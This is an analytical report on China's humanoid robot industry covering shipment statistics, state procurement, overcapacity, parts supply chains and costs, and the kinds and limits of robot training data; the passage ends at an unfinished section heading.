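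SAG, by contrast, found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about 50% a year earlier, and TechRepublic presented this as evidence that factories were putting humanoids to work. The difference is most likely because SAG counts robots that greet customers or dance at paid events as "commercial". For 70% of shipments to have gone to factories and warehouses, almost every robot not made by Unitree would have had to go there, along with some of Unitree's. But SAG writes that research, education and performances still account for a meaningful part of Unitree's sales, and AgiBot sells many of its small robots to rental companies. Counterpoint's figure of 18% for factories and warehouses, or about 4,000 robots in six months, is the better guide.

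That share is rising, but more slowly than Counterpoint once expected. In its report on 2025, the firm forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of installations in 2027, four times their present share. By August 2026 it predicted only that service and industrial uses would overtake performances, research and data production within the next five years.

Most of the third quarter's increase went to parks, shops and other public places, 东方财富网 reported. At a theme park in Zhuhai, more than 300 AgiBot robots have worked eight hours a day since 24 September, guiding visitors, serving in shops and playing table tennis, according to 紫牛新闻's *中国人形机器人上半年出货量占全球比重约77.9%，IDC 报告：智元出货规模与营收领先* (2026). Sales for education are also growing, and IDC reports that they have spread from universities to vocational colleges and to AI lessons in primary and secondary schools.

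The published totals don't show how many humanoids record training data, because IDC counts government data collection centres together with schools and stages, and Counterpoint counts data production together with research. Robots with real jobs probably record more useful data than dancing robots but less than those at data collection centres. Galbot has put its robots in pharmacies in more than two dozen Chinese cities, where they pick products off the shelf to fill online orders. Galbot's chief strategy officer, Zhao Yuli, told Reuters that picking and preparing a product takes about a minute, and the company reports a success rate above 95%. Most failures happen when the robot cannot grip an item. A pharmacy stocks 5,000 to 6,000 products, so these robots handle a far wider variety of objects than a welding arm, and their failed grips may be useful training data too.

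### How much of the demand is public

Reuters reviewed nearly 1,000 completed tenders and found that China's national, provincial and local governments spent at least $230 million in the first half of 2026 on humanoids and related items, including training systems, equipment and demonstration projects. They spent $62 million in the same months of 2025 and $6 million in 2024, Daily Observer reported.

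IDC put worldwide humanoid sales in the first half of 2026 at more than $740 million. Chinese customers bought 77.9% of the robots, so they spent about $575 million if they paid the average price. The $230 million in state tenders that Reuters reviewed equals 40% of that. The public share of robot sales could be lower, since some of the tender money paid for other things, or higher, since the tenders may not cover every state purchase and local subsidies encourage some private ones.

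Reuters concluded that government purchases and subsidies, not market forces, have created the demand so far. The growth rates only partly support this. State purchases nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, but worldwide sales, as measured by IDC, more than quadrupled. State tenders fell from the equivalent of 35% of world sales in the first half of 2025 to 31% in the first half of 2026. Spending by other customers therefore grew at least as fast as state spending, though the two sources define their totals differently.

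Some companies depend on the state much more than average. In the last quarter of 2025, UBTech won contracts worth at least $123 million from state-owned enterprises, more than its $122 million in humanoid revenue for the whole year. Chan reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese humanoid makers received orders worth over 2 billion yuan ($295 million) in 2025, many from state-owned companies for use in power plants, data centres and entertainment.

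The largest single plan is also in the public sector. State Grid, the national power utility, announced in April that it would spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs to maintain the grid and inspect substations. State media reported that each machine would save $74,000 to $119,000 a year in labour costs. Savings that large would require each robot to do at least one worker's job, but a staff member at the Liuzhou training centre told Reuters that the humanoids there did simple tasks at 20% of a person's speed.

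### Too many robot makers

China has more than 150 humanoid companies, according to the National Development and Reform Commission, its top planning agency. The commission warned in November 2025 that companies were crowding in before the technology and business models had matured. Very few of them sell many robots. The top five companies in Counterpoint's count made 86% of shipments. The remaining shipments, divided equally among the other companies, come to about 20 robots each over six months. IDC's wider count still gives an average below 80.

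Capacity is growing anyway. Lingyi iTech, a parts supplier, opened a plant in Beijing in May that assembles robots for other brands. The first-stage target is 10,000 robots a year, and the 2030 target is 500,000, two-thirds of the global shipments IDC forecasts for that year. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai start-up, has about 1,000 orders and has made a few hundred robots, but told Chan that it could deliver 5,000 within the year. IDC estimated that customers had ordered more than 35,000 humanoids by the end of 2025, about twice the number shipped that year, but those orders would keep the plants busy only briefly.

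Prices are falling, though IDC's widely quoted average is a poor measure of how fast because it moves with the mix of large and small models. It fell from about $37,000 per humanoid in the first half of 2025 to just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, but the later figure is higher than the average of about $24,000 for the whole of 2025, based on IDC's totals of $440 million and 18,000 robots. Prices for a single product are more informative. The average price of Leju's full-size Kuavo fell by 26% in 2025 to about $46,000, Reuters found, and the cost of renting a dancing robot dropped from roughly $1,500 a day to between $440 and $600. Morgan Stanley expects the average humanoid to cost 15% less in 2026.

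Many founders and investors told Reuters that consolidation could begin in late 2026 or 2027, when they expect officials to cut subsidies and back only the most credible companies. "There will 100 percent be a consolidation sooner or later", said Kevin Xu of the American investment firm Interconnected Capital. Analysts often name UBTech and Unitree as likely survivors. Investors were still enthusiastic about the sector in August. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai, giving the company a value of around $50 billion, before falling back.

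Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, argues that the excess serves a purpose. The state pays for too many companies and too much capacity, and the resulting price war forces the companies to learn quickly, though most of them fail. In other industries this kept prices so low for years that almost no company, Chinese or foreign, could make a profit, but it left China with a few companies that could compete anywhere. Lee calls waste "part of the discovery mechanism", but also warns that overcapacity is hard to unwind.

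One weakness of the comparison with electric cars and solar panels is that both were mature products when China expanded production, so buyers could judge them. Drivers could compare range and price, and power companies could compare the cost of electricity. Competition finds the best company only if customers reward the quality that will matter later. A rental company wants a robot that dances reliably, and a local government may want to help a local company win. Neither purchase shows which maker's robots could do a factory job. Orders from factories and warehouses do test this, but they are still fewer than one in five.

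China might keep its lead even if many of its robot makers went bankrupt. Some analysts told Reuters that the suppliers of motors, gears and other parts would survive, leaving foreign companies dependent on Chinese hardware.

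## Who makes the parts, and what a robot costs

The parts of a humanoid robot cost its maker anywhere from about $9,000 to $150,000, depending on the robot's size and abilities and on where the parts come from. Chinese suppliers sell many of these parts for less than anyone else, which gives Chinese robot makers a cost lead. Foreign makers can get around this by paying more. Control of a part is more serious, because buyers could not get enough of it elsewhere for years at any price. China comes close to controlling rare-earth magnets. German and Japanese companies have weaker control over precision screws, as does the American chip designer Nvidia over the computers and software that Chinese robots use.

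### Parts and their suppliers

Actuators, the units that move the joints, are the largest expense. Each combines an electric motor, gears or a screw, and the electronics that control them. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators at 40 to 60% of the cost of parts, sensors at 10 to 20%, the computer at 10 to 15%, and the frame and the battery at 5 to 10% each. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and another 50 in its latest hands.

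McKinsey names most of the suppliers below. The last column is a rough judgement of how a robot maker would cope without them.

| Part | What it does | Main suppliers | How hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motors | Turn the joints | Chinese makers of car and drone parts, and many others | Easy, at a higher price |
| Rare-earth magnets | Make small motors strong | China | Very hard at large scale |
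| Strain-wave reducers | Trade a motor's speed for force | Harmonic Drive, Sumitomo (Japan); Leaderdrive (China) | Hard, but some designs avoid them |
| Precision screws | Turn rotation into a straight push | Schaeffler (Germany), SKF (Sweden), THK and NSK (Japan) | Hard |
| Force sensors | Measure how hard the robot pushes | ATI (United States), OnRobot (Denmark) | Hard, because calibration is slow |
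| Hands | Grip and handle objects | Sharpa (Singapore), Chinese start-ups, Tesla for its own robots | No standard product exists |
| Batteries | Supply power | CATL (China), LG and Samsung (South Korea), Panasonic (Japan) | Easy |
| Computer | Runs the robot model | Nvidia (United States); Huawei and D-Robotics (China) | Possible, with slower chips and new software |

### Motors, magnets and gears

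An electric motor spins fast but with little force, whereas a robot's elbow has to move slowly and lift things. Robots usually use a small motor with a strain-wave reducer, a compact gearbox that slows the motion and can multiply the motor's turning force (torque) a hundredfold. Two companies, Harmonic Drive and Sumitomo, have 95% of the world market for these gearboxes, according to *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, an essay from the American venture capital firm a16z. The gearboxes are hard to copy because one thin metal part must flex on every turn without cracking, which takes hours of heat treatment and cutting accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre.

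Unitree mostly avoids them by using a bigger motor and a simple gearbox that multiplies torque by less than 20 (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics*, SemiAnalysis, 2026). Ordinary gear-cutting machines can make this kind of gearbox, which is up to 80% cheaper.

The drawback of a low gear ratio is heat. Suppose an elbow needs 50 newton-metres of torque. Ignoring friction, the motor must supply 0.5 newton-metres through a 100:1 reducer, or 5 through a 10:1 gearbox. A motor's torque rises in proportion to its current, but its heat rises with the square of the current, so the same motor would give off 100 times as much heat with the 10:1 gearbox. A bigger motor reduces the extra heat but doesn't eliminate it. Early versions of Unitree's G1 could hold 2 to 3 kilograms with bent arms for two or three minutes, then had to cool for about half an hour.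 By June 2026 Unitree had reshaped the motor's magnetic pull, packed in more copper wire and added cooling at the pelvis, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the G1's limit at 5 kilograms for 10 to 15 minutes. In an interview later that month, Knuhtsen gave a lower figure of five to ten minutes of work between rests.

The design that frees Unitree from Japanese gears uses bigger motors, which generally need more magnet material, and China dominates the supply. The magnets are an alloy of neodymium, iron and boron. McKinsey estimates that China has about 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and 90% of the capacity to refine the metals and make magnets. Elon Musk has said that magnet shortages affected production of Optimus. Niko Ciminelli, who advises SemiAnalysis and invests in robotics, told Schneider in *The Robots Are Here* that the United States has some neodymium but sends it to China for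 processing. Ciminelli thinks that even with enormous investment now, the country might get only a quarter of the way to catching up within a decade.

A new supplier would therefore need not only mines but also refineries, the chemicals they use and people who know how to run them. Malaysia already does some processing and Australia has some of the metals, but neither comes near China's scale.

The Chinese company Leaderdrive sometimes sells strain-wave reducers for a third of Harmonic Drive's price. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that many in the industry still consider Leaderdrive's less reliable after more than 20 years of development. A reducer that wears out sooner may be acceptable in a research laboratory but not in a car factory.

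### Screws, sensors and hands

Some robots move their legs with a screw that pushes in a straight line, much as a car jack does. Schaeffler, THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS. McKinsey expects a worse shortage of planetary roller screws, which carry heavier loads than ball screws. Ball screws also go into machine tools, so their makers already produce large numbers, whereas roller screws have few other buyers and long delivery times. A robot whose joints all rotate needs neither type, but makers who want robots to carry more are moving towards designs that combine rotating joints with screws.

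The car industry has made cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) cheap. It has done much less to lower the price of wrist force sensors, which few companies make and which need careful calibration. Touch sensors come mainly from start-ups, and no design has become standard. A robot without force or touch sensors can't record how hard it gripped a cup, so that information is missing from its training data.

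Hands are difficult because they need many small actuators in very little space. *Understanding the Costs Behind Tesla's Humanoid Robot Optimus* (Miller, 2026) reports an estimate that the hands of Optimus Gen 2 account for about $9,500, or 17%, of the total cost of its parts. In a ranking cited by MERICS, the Chinese research group ZY&YR Innovation Hub gives the United States an A for computing modules and hands, ahead of China. For motors, reducers, screws and sensors, it gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B and the United States a C. MERICS also finds that 63% of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts are Chinese. This may be consistent with China's lower grades, because a count of companies gives a maker of cheap bearings as much weight as Schaeffler.

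### Nvidia's computers and software

The robot model has to run on the robot or close to it. Nvidia sells a small computer for this, the Jetson Thor, and UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and AgiBot were among the first to receive it. The developer kit cost $3,499 at its launch in August 2025 (Zhang, 2025). The research firm ABI estimates that over 80% of humanoids use Nvidia's hardware or software, according to Humanoid Guide's *Nvidia humanoid platform powers over 80% of humanoids*. That estimate includes robots that were trained in Nvidia's software but have no Nvidia chip, so the share with an Nvidia computer on board must be lower.

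The software may be harder to replace. Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab simulate robots and the objects around them, so that a model can practise thousands of movements without breaking a real machine. Galbot used Isaac Sim to create a set of simulated grasps, and Unitree uses Isaac Lab to train its robots in complex movements. A company that switched would have to rebuild its simulations and check that what its robots had learned still worked on real machines.

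Chinese robot chips are slower than Nvidia's. Nvidia quotes 2,070 trillion operations a second for its newest Jetson module, and D-Robotics quotes 120 trillion for its RDK S100P, according to GII Research. Nvidia's figure is for coarse 4-bit arithmetic. At the more common 8 bits, its speed would be about half that, still eight or nine times the Chinese figure. GII Research estimates that robots need 200 to 500 trillion operations a second, rising to between 500 and 1,000 trillion, so a single D-Robotics chip is already too slow.

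DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology outlet, reports that some Chinese makers already build on Huawei's Ascend chips, and argues that Unitree could switch to domestic chips if it had to. The Next Web's *China’s biggest carmakers are designing their own driving chips* reports that China's four largest makers of electric cars unveiled their own driving chips in the year to June 2026. Driving chips and robot chips do similar work, turning camera images into movements many times a second, and Tesla has already adapted its own car computer for Optimus. Chinese makers could therefore probably replace Nvidia's chips, but their robots would have to run smaller models in the meantime. MERICS notes that American export controls have not focused on chips of this type.

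Unitree Robotics (2026), a leading robot maker, disclosed in its draft prospectus that imported materials made up about 20% of its spending on raw materials and parts, and warned that export controls could disrupt these imports. In March 2025, SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* had described Unitree's G1 robot as free of American components. Both could be correct if that description covers only a basic G1 without an Nvidia computer, but it can't be true of Unitree's whole range.

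### How car factories make robots cheaper

A factory that makes motors has to pay for tooling and testing before it sells the first one. Spread over a few thousand robots, these costs make each motor expensive, and McKinsey finds that most suppliers won't build dedicated lines for humanoids because there are too few orders. Companies that make parts for electric cars have already paid these costs. China built 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, of which about 12.8 million were electric or plug-in hybrid. That is more than 600 electric or plug-in hybrid vehicles for every humanoid shipped worldwide in 2025.

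Motors, power electronics, magnets, bearings and batteries carry over most easily from cars to robots. The carmaker GAC's GoMate robot runs on electric car batteries, and XPeng's Iron robot navigates with sensors and software made for driving. The parts still need some redesign. TrendForce's *Development of China’s Humanoid Robot Industry* (2026) finds that shrinking parts to fit a humanoid is much harder than making them to car standards.

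Being close to suppliers saves robot makers time as well as money. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that Chinese parts cost 20 to 40% less than Western equivalents and that samples can arrive the same or next day. A Western company may wait more than three months for a custom motor and gearbox, while Unitree can have a sample of a redesigned actuator within weeks. The American start-ups Sunday Robotics, Dyna and XDOF run their hardware teams in China for this reason.

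Unitree also gained experience from robot dogs. It sold 17,946 of them in the first nine months of 2025, five for every humanoid, and it developed its humanoids using the same motors, suppliers and production methods. Its first commercial dog cost $45,000 in 2018, and its current entry-level model starts at $1,600. Unitree now makes its own motors, gearboxes, lidar and depth cameras. It sometimes makes the motors for as little as 30 to 40% of the price of comparable Western ones.

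### Prices, targets and estimates

Some of these figures are prices that customers pay, one is a goal, and others are outsiders' estimates of what the parts cost. News reports often list them together as though they measured the same thing.

| Robot | Figure | Date | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | €11,650 (about $13,500) | 2026 | Price | MERICS |
| Unitree G1 | $27,300 | June 2026 | Price before tax | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
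| Unitree G1 | $8,976 | June 2026 | Estimated cost of parts | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| EngineAI, basic edition | $26,600 | June 2026 | Price | Chan |
| Leju Kuavo | about $46,000 | 2025 | Average price | Daily Observer |
| Matrix-3 | $99,000 | June 2026 | Price | Chan |
| Tesla Optimus | about $20,000 | No date set | Musk's target for large-scale production | Daily Observer |
| Tesla Optimus Gen 2 | $50,000–60,000 | 2025 | Morgan Stanley's estimate of parts at low volume | Daily Observer |

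The two prices for the G1 probably belong to different versions, a basic one and a better-equipped one for researchers. According to Unitree's accounts, the humanoids it sold from January to September 2025 averaged 167,600 yuan (about $23,000), down from 260,700 yuan in 2024. Much of that fall came from selling more of the mid-sized G1 and fewer of the large H1.

The estimate of $8,976 for the G1's parts implies a gross margin of 67%, which is plausible because Unitree reported 60% for its whole business in 2025. But the G1 is small and has weak arms, so its cost is a poor guide to the cost of a robot that has to lift crates all day. MERICS also lists Optimus at about €25,800, but Tesla doesn't sell it to the public, so that can't be a price customers pay.

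The brokerage Guotai Securities calculates that a humanoid becomes worth buying in China at 160,000 yuan, because it would replace a worker paid 80,000 yuan a year and pay for itself in two years. The G1 is already near that price. But a humanoid working at 20% of human speed, the rate staff reported in Liuzhou, would take ten years to pay for itself.

Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the G1 costs less than a human worker paid $30 an hour at a narrower job, moving light bins between machines in a warehouse, even with a person steering it all the time. Their calculation assumes that the robot works two shifts a day and lasts two years.

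### The cost without Chinese parts

RoboHorizon's *The Real Humanoid Robot War Is Fought in the Supply Chain* (2026) reports an analysis, cited by McKinsey, in which the parts of an Optimus Gen 2 cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. Trader Joe's *Humanoid Buy #2* (2026) attributes almost the same numbers to Morgan Stanley but applies them to humanoids in general. Chan, however, reported $46,000 as Morgan Stanley's average price for a whole humanoid in 2025, and Reuters reported a higher Morgan Stanley estimate for the parts of Optimus. These dollar amounts are uncertain because they are reported second hand and the sources differ on what they measure.

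The ratio of nearly three to one also looks high next to other estimates. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that an identical robot arm would cost about 2.2 times as much to build in the United States as in China. If Chinese parts cost 20 to 40% less than Western ones, as Knuhtsen and colleagues report, Western parts would cost only 1.25 to 1.7 times as much. The estimates may differ partly because a price comparison covers parts that Western suppliers already sell, while a robot with no Chinese parts also needs magnets and small actuators that hardly anyone outside China makes in quantity. A factor of two is a reasonable middle estimate for a whole robot.

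Sun's *Tesla can't make Optimus robot for US$20,000 without China, humanoid experts say* cites Chinese experts who say Musk can't reach that price without Chinese suppliers. Tesla already buys from them, so its dependence would become an urgent problem only if they stopped selling. Ciminelli doubts that better AI would make up for the higher cost of an American humanoid, and asks why a customer would pay $100,000 for one when a $30,000 Unitree could do 80% as much. This argument is weaker when the customer needs a task the Unitree can't do, such as plugging in a cable.

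### If either side stopped selling

If China stopped exporting magnets, motors and actuators, the tenth of the world's magnet capacity outside China could easily supply non-Chinese humanoid makers at their current output, as long as other buyers left them a small share. Those makers shipped at most about 1,200 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At a million robots a year, they would be competing with carmakers for scarce magnets, and new refineries would take years to build. China's hold on magnets therefore grows with the size of the foreign industry. China makes motors and batteries more cheaply, but foreign companies could make more of their own.

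Even a cost lead can last a long time, because investors may not want to fund competitors. Profit margins on robot parts are slim enough to discourage new companies, according to *Physical AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Reyk Knuhtsen said in the interview with Schneider that most venture capitalists won't consider investing in a metal-cutting shop. He expects that rebuilding the supply chain in the United States will need government policy.

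If Nvidia, Schaeffler, THK and NSK instead stopped selling to China, Chinese makers could keep building G1-type robots with local motors, gears and sensors. The robots would have slower computers, and heavier models would lack good screws until local factories caught up. Cheung (2025) found in *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* that Western companies still dominated most component markets and that Chinese makers also felt constrained by their reliance on foreign machine tools. Chinese makers could keep building robots more easily than they could build the strong, precise ones that factories want.

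### Foreign laboratories and Chinese robots

Before Unitree released the G1 in 2024, a researcher could hardly buy a humanoid. Agility Robotics was deploying a handful in factories, Figure was delivering fewer than ten to BMW, and Tesla was selling none. The G1 cost $30,000 to $50,000 and was sold off the shelf. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Nvidia, Apple and Meta have each bought hundreds. Knuhtsen told Schneider that access to Unitree's robots was the main driver of American progress in humanoids over the past couple of years. A few American companies sell robots with open designs, but those usually contain Chinese parts too.

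Nvidia now sells researchers a system built around a Unitree robot. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) reported that the system combines Unitree's nearly six-foot-tall H2 with a Jetson Thor computer, Nvidia's robot models and simulation software, and hands from Sharpa. Stanford University is among the intended customers.

Standard robots also help researchers build on each other's work, because a program that runs on one G1 should run on another. Unitree has encouraged this by publishing 43 software projects since 2018, and so benefits when foreign researchers improve the software for its robots. Almost all the teams at RoboCup 2026 used Chinese robots, and the teams competed largely on software.

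American laboratories can keep the Chinese humanoids they already own, but the US ban on imports of new ones may leave them with ageing models. Sales to the United States made up 13.3% of Unitree's revenue in 2025, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. Until American makers offer a comparable robot, US laboratories will depend on China for hardware. But Unitree's low prices make it cheaper for its foreign competitors to collect demonstrations.

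## What counts as robot training data

Robot training data is any recording that helps a robot model learn which movement to make in a given situation. A complete record has four parts: what the sensors picked up, what movement followed, whether it worked, and what kind of body made it. For a recording of T moments, the record is

D = {(oₜ, qₜ, aₜ) for t = 1, …, T; l, r, b}

Here oₜ stands for the camera images and other sensor readings at moment t, qₜ for the positions of the joints, and aₜ for the movement command. The instruction l, the result r and the description b of the robot's body apply to the whole recording. Training by imitation needs at least o and a. Developers use r to choose which recordings to imitate, and b to adapt the movements to another robot.

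Robot training data should include both the robot's measured positions and the commands it received. If a gripper is commanded to close to 4 centimetres but stops at 6 because a cup is in the way, the 2-centimetre difference indicates how hard the fingers are pressing. A record of measured positions alone would omit this difference.

Most recordings are incomplete, and the main kinds lack different parts. The hourly figures in the table are Chinese price quotes and cost estimates. They come from *从“采得多”到“用得上”* (2026), a DoNews column on the data industry, and *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey that describes its figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

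| Kind | Robot needed? | Where the movement comes from | What is usually missing | Rough cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Yes | The robot's own log | Touch, varied places | 300–1,000 yuan ($45–150) |
| Handheld or worn device | No | Sensors on the device | Robot joint readings | 100–300 yuan ($15–45) |
| First-person human video | No | Software estimates from the images | Joint readings, grip force | 100–200 yuan ($15–30) |
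| Simulation | No | The simulator | Real friction and contact | Very little, once built |
| Deployment data | Yes | The robot's own log | Labels for success, permission to use it | Little, if a customer pays for the work |
| Ordinary web video | No | Nowhere | The movement itself | Almost nothing to capture |

### Recordings made with a robot

In one common form of teleoperation, the operator moves a small replica of the robot's arm. A computer reads the angle of every joint in the replica and sends those angles to the robot, which copies them while its cameras film. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data for robots that handle objects, notes that this works well for two arms at once but that the replica often fits only one type of robot. Virtual reality controllers work with many types, but the computer has to convert the position of the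 operator's hand into joint angles, which can add delay and reduce precision.

After each attempt, someone puts the objects back. Other people label the footage. At a state-funded centre in Wuhan, employees add notes such as "extend arm" every few seconds, according to Emirates247's *China Bets On 'Data Farms' To Win Humanoid Robot Race* (2026).

The result can have all four parts, and the same robot can replay the movements directly. But the operator can usually see the cup but not feel it. In a user study described in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, people who controlled a robot hand through camera tracking never managed to wipe a whiteboard or type. The robot is also hard to move, so most of the scenes are set in laboratories or mock kitchens.

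The Wuhan centre has 46 robots and 70 trainers on eight-hour shifts, and it produces about 100 usable hours of data a day. Each usable hour takes 5.6 hours of trainers' time, and each robot yields about 2.2 usable hours a day. The centre paid 350,000 yuan apiece for dozens of AgiBot robots. If a robot lasts two years of 250 working days, the hardware alone costs about 320 yuan per usable hour. Trainers paid 20 yuan an hour would add about 110 yuan, before labelling and rent. Reuters heard of a much lower yield in Liuzhou, one usable movement in 50 attempts, so either the usable share must vary widely between centres or the centres must define "usable" differently.

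Deployment data comes from robots doing real work for a customer. The robot model chooses each movement, and the robot logs images, joint readings and commands. If the robot gets stuck, a person can take over, and the log then contains both the problem and a way to recover from it. The American humanoid maker Agility Robotics argues in *EXPLAINED* (2025) that customer sites have dust, glare and darkness that a laboratory can't fully reproduce. The weakness of deployment data is that, because the model chooses the movements, the log mostly contains things the model can already do, plus its mistakes, and someone still has to judge which attempts worked.

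### Recordings of people

A handheld recorder looks like a robot's gripper with a camera and a motion sensor attached. The best-known design is the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI). A person squeezes the handle to pick up a cup, and software combines the images with the sensor's readings to work out the gripper's path and rotation. Developers store each movement relative to the gripper's current position, so it doesn't matter where in the room the recording began. A robot then calculates the joint angles that would move its own gripper along the same path.

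The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies recruit people at about 20 yuan an hour to produce robot training data. The recruits tighten screws, pick fruit and fold clothes in real factories, shops and homes, with no robot present.

Gloves do the same for fingers. Magnetic gloves track 25 joints 120 times a second but lose accuracy near metal and motors, and a research-grade pair costs $5,000 to $6,300. The American start-up Sunday Robotics uses a $200 glove shaped like its robot's hand. In some designs the person wears the robot's hand itself, so recording requires only that part of the robot.

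Recordings made with handheld grippers contain no robot joint readings, and nobody knows during recording whether a robot arm could reach the same positions or move as fast. Researchers also disagree about how widely the data can be reused. Ye and colleagues say that gripper paths transfer easily to other robots, while *EgoLive* (2026) describes handheld grippers as typically tailored to particular robots. Both can be right, because a gripper's path suits many arms that hold a similar gripper but contains no finger movements for a five-fingered hand.

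First-person human video needs only a camera on the head, and *MobileEgo Anywhere* (2026) uses an iPhone mounted on a helmet. The hard part comes afterwards, because the movement has to be worked out from the images. Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *EgoScale*, a study led by Nvidia, do it in this way. Software estimates where the camera is in the room, Cₜ, and where the wrist is as seen from the camera, Hₜ. Combining them gives the wrist's position and rotation in the room, and a second step gives its movement since the start of the sequence:

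Wₜ = Cₜ Hₜ  ΔWₜ = W₀⁻¹ Wₜ

If the worker turns her head to the left while her hand stays still, the hand shifts to the right in the image. C and H change by opposite amounts, so W stays the same and ΔW correctly shows no movement. For the fingers, the software locates 21 points on the hand, then finds the joint angles within a 22-joint robot hand's limits that match those points most closely.

A human arm has no joint sensors, so Zheng and colleagues put a placeholder where a robot's joint readings would go. They then added a small set of matched recordings, with about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of a robot steered by a person. Both did similar tasks at similar tables, with the same camera positions and motion trackers. The robot recordings connect the human movements to the robot's own joints and cameras.

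A movement copied from human video can look right but fail if it requires a grip the robot can't hold. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* reports a test in which a model trained directly on human video succeeded 3% of the time, compared with 51% after researchers converted the movements and corrected them in simulation.

Recording people doing a task is faster than steering a robot through it (teleoperation), though estimates of the difference vary. *EgoHumanoid* (2026) used the same headset kit to record people and to steer a Unitree G1, and found recording people about twice as efficient. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation took two people and produced 38 attempts per person-hour, while one person with a camera produced 214. Handheld devices fall in between. When *ActiveUMI* (2025) timed people packing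 a rope into a box, the handheld device took 2.06 times as long as bare hands, and teleoperation took 3.27 times as long.

Head-camera work pays about $1 to $15 an hour, and companies usually pay only for the hours they accept. Recording at home exposes the inside of people's houses, and some collectors don't know how companies store or share the footage.

### Simulation and web video

To make simulated data, an engineer builds digital models of a robot, a table and a cup, and a program calculates how they move and touch. Planning software or a learned controller then performs the task thousands of times, with the cup in a new place each time. The simulator has exact values for every position and contact, so nobody has to label the data. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) generated 500 attempts at a task in about three hours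 on one graphics card.

Those hours don't include building the scene. The program also only approximates friction, soft materials and sensor noise, which is a bigger problem because a grip that holds in simulation may slip on a real paper cup.

Ordinary web video, by contrast, shows real physics but comes without recorded movement data. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) surveys one way around this, which is to use networks that learn from video to predict what will happen next. A developer can use such a network to generate a video of a cup being lifted, then use a second network, trained on recordings with known movements, to infer which movement would produce each frame. Web video can therefore teach a model a lot about objects, but linking that knowledge to a particular robot arm still requires another kind of data.

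### Five hard cases

A welding arm that repeats a fixed program logs its joint positions and commands, and the factory knows whether each weld passed inspection. But many such arms have no camera, and the runs hardly vary. Once a network trained on these logs predicts the weld correctly, the loss is close to zero, and another million welds would barely change the weights. Yao Maoqing, a co-founder of AgiBot, argues in the DoNews column that a million hours of any one robot task may have little training value, because hours measure a producer's capacity, not the quality of its data. Data from a welding arm that used a camera to follow irregular seams would be more useful.

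The dancing humanoid also repeats a preset routine, and it touches only the floor. Its logs could help engineers improve its balance but would not teach a model to handle objects.

A remotely steered robot that stacks real products in a real shop can supply all four parts, but it produces no data unless someone saves the video. Because it combines teleoperation with deployment, its recordings would be among the best available. They are less useful if the operator watched through a separate ceiling camera, because the operator may have reacted to things that the robot's own cameras did not capture.

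A worker who wears a head camera while folding sheets produces usable training data without a robot. The images show whether the sheet ended up folded, and software can estimate her wrist and finger movements from them, although the cloth often hides her fingers. The images don't record how hard she grips.

A failed grasp is useful if someone labels it as a failure. A developer can then train a network to predict which grasps will fail, or use the robot's recovery as a demonstration. Without the label, a model trained by imitation would learn to copy the mistake. Ye and colleagues describe an early project that recorded about 580,000 automatic grasp attempts, both successes and failures, and say that failure and recovery data are still scarce. Beijing's city government lists error labels among the fields it wants in a gripper dataset (北京市经济和信息化局, *2026年第三批高质量数据集需求清单*, 2026).

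### Why one robot's data may not suit another

Consider an arm with a shoulder, an elbow and two segments of equal length L, moving in a plane. With the shoulder at angle θ₁ and the elbow at θ₂, the gripper is at

x = L cos θ₁ + L cos(θ₁ + θ₂)  y = L sin θ₁ + L sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

A robot arm with two 30-centimetre segments reaches a cup 26 centimetres out and 45 up when its shoulder is at 30 degrees and its elbow at 60. If the segments are 35 centimetres long, the same angles put the gripper 30.3 centimetres out and 52.5 up, almost 9 centimetres from the cup.

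Recording the gripper's position instead of the joint angles makes data much easier to share between robots, because each robot can calculate its own angles. It doesn't help if an object is out of the second robot's reach, or if one system measures distances from the robot's base and the other from its camera. Hands are harder to reconcile, because a simple gripper needs one number, its opening, while a 22-joint hand needs 22. Camera placement also causes problems, since images from a camera on the head look different from the wrist views a model was trained on.

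Putting the files into one format doesn't remove these differences. Ye and colleagues converted about 10,200 hours of robot recordings from six families of datasets into a common format so that one program could load them all, but they stress that the controls are still not interchangeable. Their automatic checks flagged 1.3% of the hours for faults such as sudden jumps, but they can't establish whether the robot completed its task.

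Companies don't agree on the labels either. According to the DoNews column, nobody can yet say whether two factories mean the same thing when they log a task as completed. China's first quality standard for such datasets, in force since 1 November 2026, covers consistency and completeness, among other things. It should make records easier to compare, but the robots will still have different arms and hands. For now, DoNews reports, a training centre that wants data for several robot bodies has to buy several brands of robot. Jay Huang of the research firm Bernstein told Emirates247 that making data portable between robots is still a research problem, though progress is likely.

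### Which robots in the national counts produce usable data

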